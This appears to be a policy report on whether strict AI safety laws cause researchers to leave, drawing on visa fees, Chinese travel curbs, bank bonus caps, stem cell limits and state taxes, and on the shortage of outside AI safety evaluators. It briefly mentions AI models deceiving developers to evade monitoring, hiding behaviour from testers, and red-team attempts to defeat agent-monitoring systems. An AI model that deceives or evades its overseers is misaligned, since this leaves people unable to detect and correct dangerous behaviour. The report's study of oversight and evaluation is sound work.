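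In September 2025 President Trump introduced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreigners. It mainly affected workers still abroad. Foreign students already in the country were generally exempt (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*).

The White House said that the $100,000 H-1B payment had reduced requests for processing at US consulates by nearly 97 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). Registrations by the largest IT outsourcing companies fell by 92 per cent. Those companies hire few frontier researchers, so the figures are weak evidence about people who build advanced models. The payment equals 2 per cent of a year's pay for a researcher with a $5 million package, but two-thirds for a junior researcher hired by a university at $150,000.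 It is therefore more likely to reduce the number of people who become experts than to keep out existing ones.

Courts have since stopped the government from collecting the $100,000 H-1B fee. A federal judge sided with 20 states and voided it in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas* (2026). Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and a California court blocked it on September 30. In early October, employers did not have to pay it, but the government was appealing the June decision, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee* (2026). The administration has also proposed a separate $103,265 fee that would affect foreign graduates of American universities, many of whom the original fee did not cover.

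A government could use visas to offset the effect of a strict safety rule on recruitment. If the rule made a job worth $0.2 million less to a foreign researcher, a fast route to permanent residence might more than make up for it. Other countries' visa limits can also discourage researchers from leaving. If American visas are scarce, a researcher in Paris who dislikes a European rule will find it harder to take a job in the United States. But companies can respond to visa limits by creating jobs where researchers already live. Pavithran reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has been expanding in India.

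### Travel restrictions in China

China has begun to restrict overseas travel by some AI researchers. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. According to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials chose people by their importance to the country, not just their seniority. Nobody outside the government knows how many people the restrictions cover.

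Broader rules that took effect on 15 September let China bar citizens from leaving if it decides that they endanger "industrial or technological security" or if they break its technology export rules. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warned that officials could define such offences vaguely and change the definitions easily, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

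An AI company that moves abroad can still be within reach of the government it left. Manus started in China and relocated to Singapore, and Meta later agreed to buy it for $2 billion. China demanded that Meta undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country during its investigation.

China imposed these restrictions to protect its technology, but they could also make a strict safety rule easier to sustain, because researchers who disliked it could not leave. However, they can also deter newcomers, as non-compete clauses do. Engineers who want to work abroad may leave earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important, and those already overseas may decide not to return. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said that China had done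 well at bringing people home but that these returns might now be "one way journeys".

California cannot stop its residents from moving to Texas. If it imposed a strict requirement, it could lose fewer researchers by applying the requirement to the models companies sell in the state rather than to the research they do there.

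## Evidence from other fields where skilled people could leave

Few governments have imposed strict safety rules on AI, so nobody has measured how many AI researchers leave in response. But governments have put costs and restrictions on other specialists who could move, including bankers, biologists and inventors. Critics often predicted that the best people would leave, and researchers later checked whether they did.

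### The European cap on bankers' bonuses

After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed bonuses for encouraging bankers to take reckless risks. Since January 2014 the European Union has limited a senior banker's variable pay, which is mostly bonuses, to 100 per cent of their fixed pay, or 200 per cent if shareholders agree. The cap applies to top managers and to "material risk takers", such as traders whose decisions could endanger the bank, but it does not limit total pay.

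Opponents of the EU's cap on bankers' incentive pay argued that banks would find it harder to attract good executives and traders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025). The cap covered foreign subsidiaries of EU banks, but a trader could escape it by joining an American bank in New York.

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018), in *Effectiveness and (In)Efficiencies of Compensation Regulation*, tested whether the bonus cap made management-board members leave, using data on 45 banks in 14 EU countries between 2010 and 2016. Some executives' contracts in 2013 allowed a bonus of more than 200 per cent of fixed pay, so their banks had to change them. Other executives' contracts already complied. If the cap drove people out, departures should have risen more among executives whose contracts had to change. This method,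 called difference-in-differences, removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession.

Departures rose more among the affected executives, but the increase came from chief executives of badly performing banks. Colonnello and his co-authors think shareholders probably pushed many of them out, since an executive who leaves after a good year is more likely to have chosen to go. The best-paid and most experienced executives, who should have had the best outside options, were no more likely than others to leave after the cap. Of the departing executives whose later careers the economists could trace, only 27 per cent became executives at another bank or company.

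Banks kept their executives by changing how they paid them. Colonnello and colleagues found that fixed pay rose, maximum bonuses fell and expected pay did not change significantly. For example, an executive might have earned €1 million in fixed pay and expected to get half of a maximum bonus of €4 million, making their expected pay €3 million. The bank could comply with the 200 per cent limit by raising fixed pay to €1.5 million and lowering the maximum bonus to €3 million. Expected pay would still be €3 million, and a cautious executive would prefer the new contract because it guarantees more of the money.

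The study included only 24 affected executives at nine banks, so it could easily have missed a moderate rise in resignations. The journal version, *Compensation Regulation in Banking* (Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner, 2023), still describes the evidence as only suggestive.

Data on a larger group of bankers also show that employers offset the cap. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) studied material risk takers at six major UK banks from 2014 to 2019. When a banker's bonus passed 175 per cent of fixed pay, their fixed pay grew about 5 per cent more over the next year than that of similar colleagues further from the limit, and their total pay did not grow significantly more slowly. Banks did this mainly with "role-based allowances", extra payments tied to a particular job. Only about 4 per cent of the bankers came this close to the limit, so the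 adjustment cost the banks fairly little. The study did not count departures.

The higher fixed pay may have defeated the purpose of the cap. Colonnello and his co-authors found no evidence that affected banks became safer, and some measures of risk rose, including the cost of insuring against a bank's default. In the Halle Institute for Economic Research's *Study on Europe's top bankers*, Koetter compared guaranteed pay to insurance, because bankers receive it whether or not they succeed. An AI developer that raised salaries during a training pause would not undermine the pause in this way, because training would remain paused however much its researchers earned.

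### Why Britain removed the cap

British regulators had opposed the EU's cap on bankers' bonuses when it was being negotiated, and after Brexit they could abolish it. In the Bank of England's *CP15/22* (2022), a joint consultation with the Financial Conduct Authority, they argued that the cap had pushed up fixed pay, which banks cannot easily cut in a downturn, and had reduced the share of pay that banks could withhold or take back if misconduct came to light. They found no conclusive evidence that the cap had reduced risk-taking.

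The regulators were also worried that the bonus cap had made it harder for banks to hire skilled people from technology companies and from countries without a cap, such as the United States, Switzerland and Singapore. Their evidence was thin. They cited "some evidence" that the cap had limited labour mobility, but did not report that large numbers of bankers had left. The Bank of England again gave labour mobility and international competitiveness among the reasons when it announced the final decision. The cap ended in Britain on 31 October 2023.

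A rule can therefore lose political support partly because of worries about talent, even if few people have left. The regulators may also have been right about recruitment, since a study of departing executives does not include people who never applied. Under an AI safety rule, a frontier developer might likewise keep nearly all its staff while fewer researchers from abroad or from other industries accepted its offers.

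### Federal limits on stem cell research

American stem cell policy restricted scientists' work itself, whereas the bonus cap mainly changed bankers' pay. Embryonic stem cells are valuable for research because they can develop into any type of cell in the body, but scientists usually have to destroy an embryo to obtain them. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. A cell line is a supply of cells that scientists keep growing from one original source. Scientists could still use newer lines with private money.

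Besides finding the money, a scientist had to set up a separate laboratory with its own staff, equipment and supplies. In The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute in San Diego said he was limiting his work in the field because it took time and resources from other projects.

Many people feared that scientists would emigrate, and one prominent case seemed to confirm it. Roger Pedersen left the University of California, San Francisco, for Britain in 2001, citing political uncertainty that threatened his research. He decided to leave before Bush announced the policy, because he feared a restriction.

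Levine (2006), in *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*, surveyed scientists to find out how many other scientists might follow. He received usable answers from 365 American stem cell scientists in 2005 and from 1,029 researchers in less controversial areas of biomedicine a few months later. Among heads of laboratories, 34 per cent of the stem cell scientists said they were likely to leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21 per cent of the other researchers.

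The federal policy applied in every state, so it could not explain why stem cell scientists in some states were keener to leave than those in others, but state laws differed. Louisiana and South Dakota, among others, restricted research on embryos, while California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. Levine compared scientists across states, adjusting for age, tenure and anything about a state that affected all biomedical researchers, such as low salaries. Working in a restrictive state raised a stem cell scientist's stated likelihood of leaving by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

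Levine's survey is some of the closest available evidence on how researchers react to a rule against part of their work, but it measures only what they said they might do. Moving is much harder than ticking a box on a survey, because a scientist who moves has to rebuild a laboratory. Only 35 per cent of the stem cell scientists whom Levine contacted gave usable answers, so they may be unrepresentative, as may the respondents in the surveys of AI researchers. Later records of where stem cell scientists worked show research shifting towards states that supported it, but the major changes in law had only a minor effect on whether scientists moved.

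Levine's survey also suggests why people stayed. When he asked what would matter most in a decision to move, nearly 37 per cent of laboratory heads chose the strength of the collaborator network at the new institution, while only 15 per cent chose state funding for stem cell research. An AI researcher would similarly have to consider whether the people they work best with would move too.

### How American laboratories recovered

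Research can suffer even if nobody moves. In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured how much work American scientists produced after the restriction. They took the most important embryonic stem cell papers from before the restriction, listed in a government report, and counted the later papers that cited them. To estimate how American stem cell research would have grown without the restriction, they also counted citations to early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Scientists discovered RNA interference at about the same time, and the restriction did not affect it.

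American scientists published 35 to 40 per cent fewer papers building on the early work than they otherwise would have. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007.

The recovery was uneven. Scientists at elite universities made up nearly all the lost ground, and papers with foreign co-authors suffered less than those with only American authors. Furman and colleagues concluded, partly from conversations with scientists, that elite universities had found other funding and that scientists could also continue by working with people in less restrictive countries. A biologist could keep their job in Boston while a colleague in Britain did the restricted experiment.

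Frontier developers already pay for their own research, so losing federal grants would hardly affect them. A law that limited large training runs would be much harder to avoid, because it would apply to privately funded runs too. Researchers could still collaborate with colleagues abroad, and this would be easier for a company than for a university. A developer with offices in San Francisco and London could assign a banned experiment to its London team without asking anyone to move.

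Speed also matters more in AI than in stem cell research. Stem cell researchers lost about three years before the field began to recover, but the delay did limited lasting damage to America's position. Frontier AI developers may be only months apart, so a country could lose its lead after a much shorter delay.

### Cambridge's recombinant DNA ordinance

One local safety law may even have attracted an industry. In the 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some people feared that this recombinant DNA research would create dangerous microbes. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for the research, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up a citizens' review board. The board heard 75 hours of testimony, and in February 1977 the city council allowed the research under rules slightly stricter than the federal guidelines, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's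 Law'*.

In *The Gene-Splicers Return*, McKibben (1980) recalled that many people had feared these rules, the strictest local ones in the country, had scared scientists away. He also reported that Biogen, a young biotechnology company based in Switzerland, planned to build a large facility in Cambridge. Biogen opened its laboratory there in 1982, other companies followed, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

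A common explanation is that companies liked having settled rules. A company that built a laboratory elsewhere risked a ban after it had spent the money, whereas Cambridge had already decided to allow the research. Biogen's lawyer, Kenneth Novack, made this point when he told The Harvard Crimson (1980) that the city had chosen to allow the research under strict guidelines rather than ban it or leave it unregulated.

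In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom*, the historian Robin Scheffler gives further reasons to believe this. Federal rules covered only laboratory research, but the local laws also covered products, so a company knew which rules it would face when it began to manufacture. Activists were the first to ask for local rules, but property developers and the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, later asked for them. Companies are unlikely to have asked for rules that drove away their staff, although established companies sometimes favour rules that make it harder for newcomers to compete.

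The rules were less settled than this account implies. Two weeks after Biogen announced its plan, the city council decided that manufacturing with recombinant DNA raised new questions and reconvened the review board. The Crimson reported that the resulting rules might be strict enough to force out Biogen and other companies. Biogen came anyway, so it must have had other reasons to choose Cambridge or enough confidence in how the city would decide.

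The universities are the most obvious of those reasons. Scientists often start companies close to their own laboratories, and The Harvard Crimson lists Walter Gilbert of Harvard and Phillip Sharp of MIT among Biogen's founders. But universities do not always keep an industry nearby. The Metropole's *David Clem* (2023) notes that the computing industry had left Cambridge for the suburbs along Route 128, even though Harvard and MIT were in the city.

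Cambridge also had plenty of space. Its eastern side was in serious economic decline after the Second World War, and MIT helped redevelop it from the 1960s. The first biotechnology companies moved into converted warehouses and offices, according to Banker & Tradesman's *A New Industry Emerges in Cambridge’s Industrial Wasteland*. Developers such as David Clem later put up buildings designed for them.

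Empty buildings and good universities do not fully explain why companies preferred Cambridge to its neighbours. Boston is just across the river from MIT, yet Electronic Design's *Rise of biotech firms offers lessons for other industries* reports that some companies chose Cambridge after meeting resistance in Boston and other nearby towns. This supports the idea that a clear legal position helped, but one city's history cannot show how much. A better test would compare research university towns that settled their rules early with similar towns that did not.

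The Cambridge ordinance is a reason to doubt that safety rules always repel AI researchers. A developer might prefer a state with a published safety test to one where legislators keep threatening a moratorium. But Cambridge's rules let scientists continue their work with extra precautions, so they don't show what happens when a government stops researchers from doing the work they came to do.

### State taxes and star scientists

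Tax studies provide the best measurements of how strongly specialists respond to differences in pay. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (Moretti and Wilson, 2017) uses more than three decades of patent records to track moves between American states by "star scientists", people with unusually many patents.

The estimated long-run elasticity for personal income tax was 1.8, which means that if a tax rise lowers scientists' take-home pay in one state by 1 per cent compared with another, about 1.8 per cent fewer of them move there from the other state each year. If 100 star scientists a year had been moving to a state and a tax rise cut their take-home pay there by 5 per cent, arrivals would eventually fall to about 91 a year.

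This is a strong response, but the elasticity describes the number of scientists who move in a year, which is usually small compared with the number who stay. It does not mean that 9 per cent of the scientists already living in the state would leave. Moretti and Wilson also found that the effect is small at first and grows over time. A state that raises its taxes could therefore lose few scientists in the first year or two but a substantial number over a decade.

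Moretti and Wilson found no sign that tax changes followed changes in the fortunes of local innovative companies. They checked this because states may raise taxes when their economies are already weakening, in which case scientists might be leaving for other reasons.

Moretti and Wilson also found that star scientists moved away from states with high corporate taxes, with an overall elasticity of 1.9. But some states tax a company only according to how much it sells there, wherever its staff work. In those states, they found that corporate tax had no effect on where scientists lived, because a company could not reduce its tax bill by moving them. This supports the earlier point that a safety law on the models sold in a state gives developers little reason to move their researchers.

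Moving between countries is harder, but some people still do it for tax reasons. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (2016), by Ufuk Akcigit, Salomé Baslandze and Stefanie Stantcheva, found that top tax rates in several countries influenced where the most productive inventors chose to live, and that foreigners responded much more than people living in their home country. A strict American AI rule might therefore most affect researchers from abroad.

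In the stay-or-leave model, a pause reduced the value of a researcher's job by a fifth, from $5.0 million to $4.0 million. If a state adopted a rule that permanently lowered AI researchers' pay by a fifth, and they responded as star scientists respond to state taxes, about a third fewer would move there each year. This estimate is rough because taxes rarely differ that much between states. A single pause would have less effect than a permanent pay cut.

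### Where AI safety rules fit

The table compares these rules with three possible AI safety requirements.

| Rule | What it affects | Equal alternative elsewhere | Can employers offset the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bonus cap | The form of pay | Yes, at banks outside the EU | Yes, with higher fixed pay |
| Stem cell funding limits | The work | In some other countries | Partly, with private money |
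| Cambridge ordinance | The work, but only slightly | In few nearby towns | Yes, by taking precautions |
| State income tax | The amount of pay | Yes, in other states | Partly, with higher pay |
| One AI company pauses training | Pay and the work | Yes, at competitors | Partly, with cash and other projects |
| A country requires safety tests before sale | Mainly pay, through delays | Not at companies selling in that country | Largely, with higher pay |
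| A country bans some AI research | The work | Abroad, if computing power is available | Hardly at all |

The bonus cap suggests that good alternatives alone don't cause an exodus. Bankers could have gone to New York or Singapore, but few had a reason to, because their employers made up for what they lost. State taxes are harder to offset, because an employer has to pay more every year and the state taxes the raise as well.

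Frontier developers could afford to offset a large loss of pay. In the earlier example, compensating 200 researchers for a pause cost a company $160 million, about 9 per cent of what Anthropic spent on personnel in a single quarter. A smaller developer might not have the money, so it could lose researchers under a rule that lowered pay, while richer competitors kept theirs.

Higher pay is less likely to keep researchers when a rule bans the work they want to do. Extra salary would not have let Fred Gage use a new cell line in a federally funded laboratory, and it would not let an AI researcher run a banned experiment. A ban on research is therefore the most likely of the three AI requirements to drive people abroad.

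Even so, the stem cell case suggests that many researchers would stay and look for a way to continue their work. Elite universities used private money to keep their scientists working, and others relied on foreign partners. A frontier developer could respond to a research ban by running the experiment at a laboratory abroad and directing it from home. A government that counted only emigrating researchers would then wrongly conclude that its ban was working.

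## Safety laws and the shortage of people who can do the work

A company needs safety specialists to meet a strict requirement, even if it keeps all its capability researchers. Higher pay does little to relieve a shortage of these specialists in the short run, because it mostly moves them between employers. Complying with the laws that California, New York and the European Union have adopted takes fewer of them than one might expect, but some of the bills before Congress would require many more.

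### What California requires

SB 53, California's transparency act, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that the model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

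Lawyers and managers can do much of this work. They can draft the framework, publish any important change to it, with the reasons, within 30 days, and report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities.

Other duties need safety specialists. The developer has to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model is dangerous and whether the safeguards work, and then follow the framework. It also has to send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. Even incident reports can require a specialist. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk, and a lawyer reading the model's logs would struggle to tell whether that had happened.

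SB 53 lets each developer choose its own tests. A company with few specialists could promise three tests in its framework instead of ten and still comply. It also does not have to hire outside reviewers. It must describe its approach to using them and state how far they were involved with each model, but it could truthfully state that they were not involved.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

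New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers of frontier models will have to file disclosures, publish documents on how they manage risk and report safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, which puts more pressure on whoever has to work out what a model did. Earlier drafts also required third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the act lets a new state office make rules. The act's technical demands could therefore grow.

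According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Illinois will require a compliance audit, an independent review of whether a company has met its obligations, every year from 2028. A consulting firm could probably train its staff to check that a developer ran the tests it had promised and recorded the results, but only a safety specialist could judge whether those tests would have revealed a dangerous ability.

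*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that states should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency is also practical when specialists are scarce, since a company can publish what it already knows without running new tests.

The EU AI Act requires more technical work. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, notes that a code of practice sets out these duties in more detail. Developers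 can sign the code to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

Signatories to the EU code are expected to have qualified outside evaluators test their models, unless a model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed. A developer is also exempt if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and still could not appoint anyone. It may then rely on its own tests, but has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This second exception is evidently there in case evaluators are hard to find.

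| Law | Work for lawyers and managers | Work for safety specialists | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports | Tests promised in the framework, assessments of internal use | Optional |
| New York's RAISE Act | Risk documents, disclosures, incident reports | Tests behind the risk documents | Not required |
| Illinois law | Safety framework, incident reports | Tests behind the framework | Yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
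| EU AI Act and code | Documents, incident reports | Model evaluations, attacks on models, safeguards | Expected under the code, with exceptions |

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three much more demanding laws that members of Congress had proposed by December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

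Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills would rely on third-party evaluators, which are organisations outside company and government that test models or review safety claims. Both would therefore directly increase demand for these evaluators.

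The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. Officials could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grew and require a certain level of human oversight. The government would have to hire many of the specialists needed for this work itself.

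None of these bills was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that one of the 11 AI bills House committees had approved would require outside audits, but that none had reached a vote of the full House. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety legislation, though its scope and timing are uncertain with a Republican president.

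The first test of the supply of auditors may come sooner. The companies that signed the White House accord in September agreed to have both internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire their external auditors by 31 December. The accord is voluntary, but the deadline means several companies will be looking for the same kind of expert at the same time.

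### How many specialists there are

Estimates of the number of safety specialists are even less reliable than those for capability researchers. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Researcher Gap Model* put the number of unfilled AI safety positions at 300 to 800 in late 2025, or 30 to 50 per cent of what was needed. If those percentages are shares of all positions, there were about 1,000 to 1,600 positions, of which 700 to 800 were filled. These figures are best treated as a rough guess, because they come from a model with a machine-written summary rather than a count of named people at known organisations.

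Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers depend as much on who is counted as on how they are counted. A broad count could include both someone who studies the theory of how an AI system forms goals and someone who tests whether a model can help make a virus, but only the second could do a dangerous-capability test right away. The number of people able to lead an outside review of a frontier developer is probably much smaller than any count of the whole field.

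The same wiki estimates that training programmes produce 220 to 450 researchers a year and that the field needs 500 to 1,500. Many of these new researchers are not ready to work alone. People who run safety organisations say they have plenty of talented junior applicants but too few senior staff to supervise them. An organisation that can't spare anyone to train beginners hires only people who need little help, so it may report a shortage while turning away hundreds of applicants.

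Pay for experienced people has risen accordingly. OpenAI advertised a safety research job at $295,000 to $445,000 a year, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. Anthropic pays participants in its safety fellowship $3,850 a week, which would come to about $200,000 over a full year.

METR, the best-known third-party evaluator of frontier models, advertises salaries of up to $503,000 and still has trouble filling its jobs. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in the summer of 2026 that she would ideally make the organisation, which then had about 35 employees, several times larger, and that a lack of talent, not money, was holding it back. One of its researchers, Neev Parikh, said the shortage already limited how many questions they could study, and that he would be delighted if the field grew tenfold. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境*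 (2026) relays both comments from Business Insider.

METR's finances support Barnes's account. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to Business Standard. Even if all 35 employees earned the top advertised salary, that would cover four years of salaries.

However, METR has hired some people. METR told supporters in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, that it had recruited excellent researchers, some of them from leading doctoral programmes. An organisation has reasons to sound successful to its donors and short of staff to the press, but both accounts can be true, because METR may be able to find several good people in a few months and still be far from the size that Barnes wants.

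METR pays roughly the same salaries as frontier developers but cannot offer shares. A researcher who left a $445,000 job at OpenAI for a $503,000 job at METR might gain $58,000 a year in salary but give up $1.5 million a year in shares, the average stock compensation at OpenAI.

Owning shares can also disqualify potential evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But the people who best understand how frontier models behave have often worked at frontier developers. A former Anthropic researcher would have to sell their Anthropic stock before reviewing the company, and one from OpenAI might still own shares in that competitor.

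### How many reviews the field could do

An unusually thorough outside review of an AI company can take months. In 2026, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

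Suppose a review like this takes five specialists 11 weeks, and five developers each need one every three months. That makes 20 reviews a year, or 1,100 person-weeks of work. If each specialist works 46 weeks a year, the reviews would need about 24 full-time specialists.

Twenty-four people is a tiny number compared with the thousands at OpenAI or Anthropic, but more than two-thirds of METR's staff in the summer of 2026. Some of that staff work on operations and policy, and METR also needs researchers to develop new tests, so it could do little else if it took on all 20 reviews.

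The answer depends heavily on the type of review. METR has also done much smaller reviews. In October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit, published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. At the other extreme, Anthropic has given six METR employees office space and continuing access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

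| Type of review | Specialists | Duration | Amount required | Full-time specialists needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of one safeguard | 2 | 3 weeks | 20 a year | about 3 |
| Thorough review | 5 | 11 weeks | 20 a year | about 24 |
| Team inside the company | 6 | All year | 5 developers | 30 |

METR's published work gives some idea of its capacity. Between January and early November 2026, it released at least ten reviews or tests of frontier developers and their models. Seven dealt only with Anthropic, two only with OpenAI, and one with both companies as well as Google and Meta. Anthropic received so much scrutiny partly at its own invitation. A law that required as much scrutiny of every frontier developer would multiply the work several times.

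Organisations other than METR can also do reviews. Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, and Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. But these organisations cannot simply take over METR's work. An expert in viruses can judge whether a model gives useful advice on making one, but may know little about how a model could hide its behaviour from its testers.

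Each review may also take more work. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits to be mandatory, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. If a thorough review needed eight specialists for 16 weeks, 20 reviews would occupy about 56 people for a working year.

### What happens when there are too few reviewers

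A shortage of reviewers has different effects under different laws. If a company needed approval for each release, as the MONITOR Act proposes, the shortage would probably delay releases. Suppose companies needed 20 thorough reviews a year, but only 15 specialists were available, in three teams of five. Each team could finish about four reviews a year, so they would complete 12 or 13 in total. By the end of the first year, the backlog would take about seven months to clear.

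A delay like that could also lead a company's capability researchers to leave. At the discount rate used earlier, postponing all profits by seven months would lower the value of the company's shares by about 10 per cent. In the stay-or-leave model, a fall of roughly half that size was enough to make the researcher leave.

A law that binds every developer would normally prevent this, but a queue for safety review does not delay every developer equally. If the rival's model had gone through review first, the rival's shares would keep their value and the researcher would again gain by moving. A shortage of safety specialists can therefore undo part of the benefit of covering every developer. The richest companies could make this worse by booking evaluators months ahead. A regulator could limit the problem by assigning reviewers and setting the order of reviews itself.

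If a law set a deadline for a review but did not specify how thorough it had to be, reviewers would probably do less. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this is already happening at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and notes that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners backed by decades of established practice.

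Small reviews can still find problems. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. But when a small team finds nothing, that is little reassurance, because there may be faults in the parts it did not have time to check. A regulator that accepted short reviews could catch some bad safeguards but would have weak grounds for declaring a model safe.

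Secrecy makes the few reviewers with access even harder to replace, and hiring more specialists would not solve the lack of access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. Without the redactions, academics and volunteers could have checked the analysis for free. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although Anthropic later said it could not veto METR's findings and could require only narrow redactions.

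Under some rules, companies can rely on their own tests when outside evaluators are scarce. The EU code allows this if a developer cannot find an evaluator. When Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it argued that broad outside review was not feasible because no well-established organisations could do it. Williams and Freund replied that even if this was true, Anthropic could have helped create such organisations by committing to work with them.

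Eight months later, Anthropic started giving METR employee-like access without waiting for METR to become much larger. The shortage was real, but the company had more choice about how to respond than it suggested in February. An exception for companies that cannot find reviewers also gives them less reason to look hard. A law could reduce this problem by having the regulator confirm that no suitable evaluator was available.

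A company's own tests need specialists too. Its employees know the models well and don't have to negotiate for access, so they may test better than outsiders. But they also own shares that lose value if a test delays a release. Under California's law, there is also a risk that a company without enough staff for its tests will write a framework that is easier to meet. It could then publish the framework and complete the tests on time, so no delay would alert the state that anything was missing.

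### Whether a legal duty would bring in more people

Supporters of mandatory reviews can answer that the shortage exists partly because reviews are not mandatory. Few people prepare for a career as an AI auditor when companies can cancel the work at any time. METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks clear regulation might persuade more employees of AI companies to join his organisation, even without receiving shares, and that the field could then grow very quickly. His organisation would benefit from such a law, but he also sees more of the hiring process than most people.

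Some evidence supports his view. Accenture's AI business began working with Anthropic on evaluations while outside review was still voluntary, and a large consulting firm would probably invest more if the law guaranteed customers. People can also enter from related fields. Someone at METR once estimated that only two or three of its employees had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety, though another person recognised about half the staff from years of involvement in the field.

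Training takes time, however, and at first it takes up the time of specialists who are already scarce. Suppose 24 specialists can do 20 thorough reviews a year, and each spends a quarter of their time supervising two trainees. For the first 18 months, if the trainees contribute little, the group can do only 15 reviews a year. After that it has 72 trained people and can do 60. But if AI companies hire away half the trainees by offering them shares, the remaining 48 people can do only 40.

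Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. Hashim considers this delay the Act's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly, but it would also give evaluators time to train staff. Illinois's first audits are likewise not due until 2028. A government could make better use of such a delay by paying for training and starting with voluntary reviews, so that evaluators had some experience before the first binding ones.

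A safety law could also reduce the number of specialists needed by requiring a thorough review only when a model was much more capable than the last one or ran with new safeguards. The EU code already waives outside tests for some models that are no riskier than earlier ones. If five of the 20 yearly reviews were thorough and the other 15 were three-week checks by two people, the work would need about eight full-time specialists instead of 24. Deciding which models could safely receive the shorter check would be difficult, since developers have an interest in describing each new model as a small improvement.

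## Regulators competing for the same specialists

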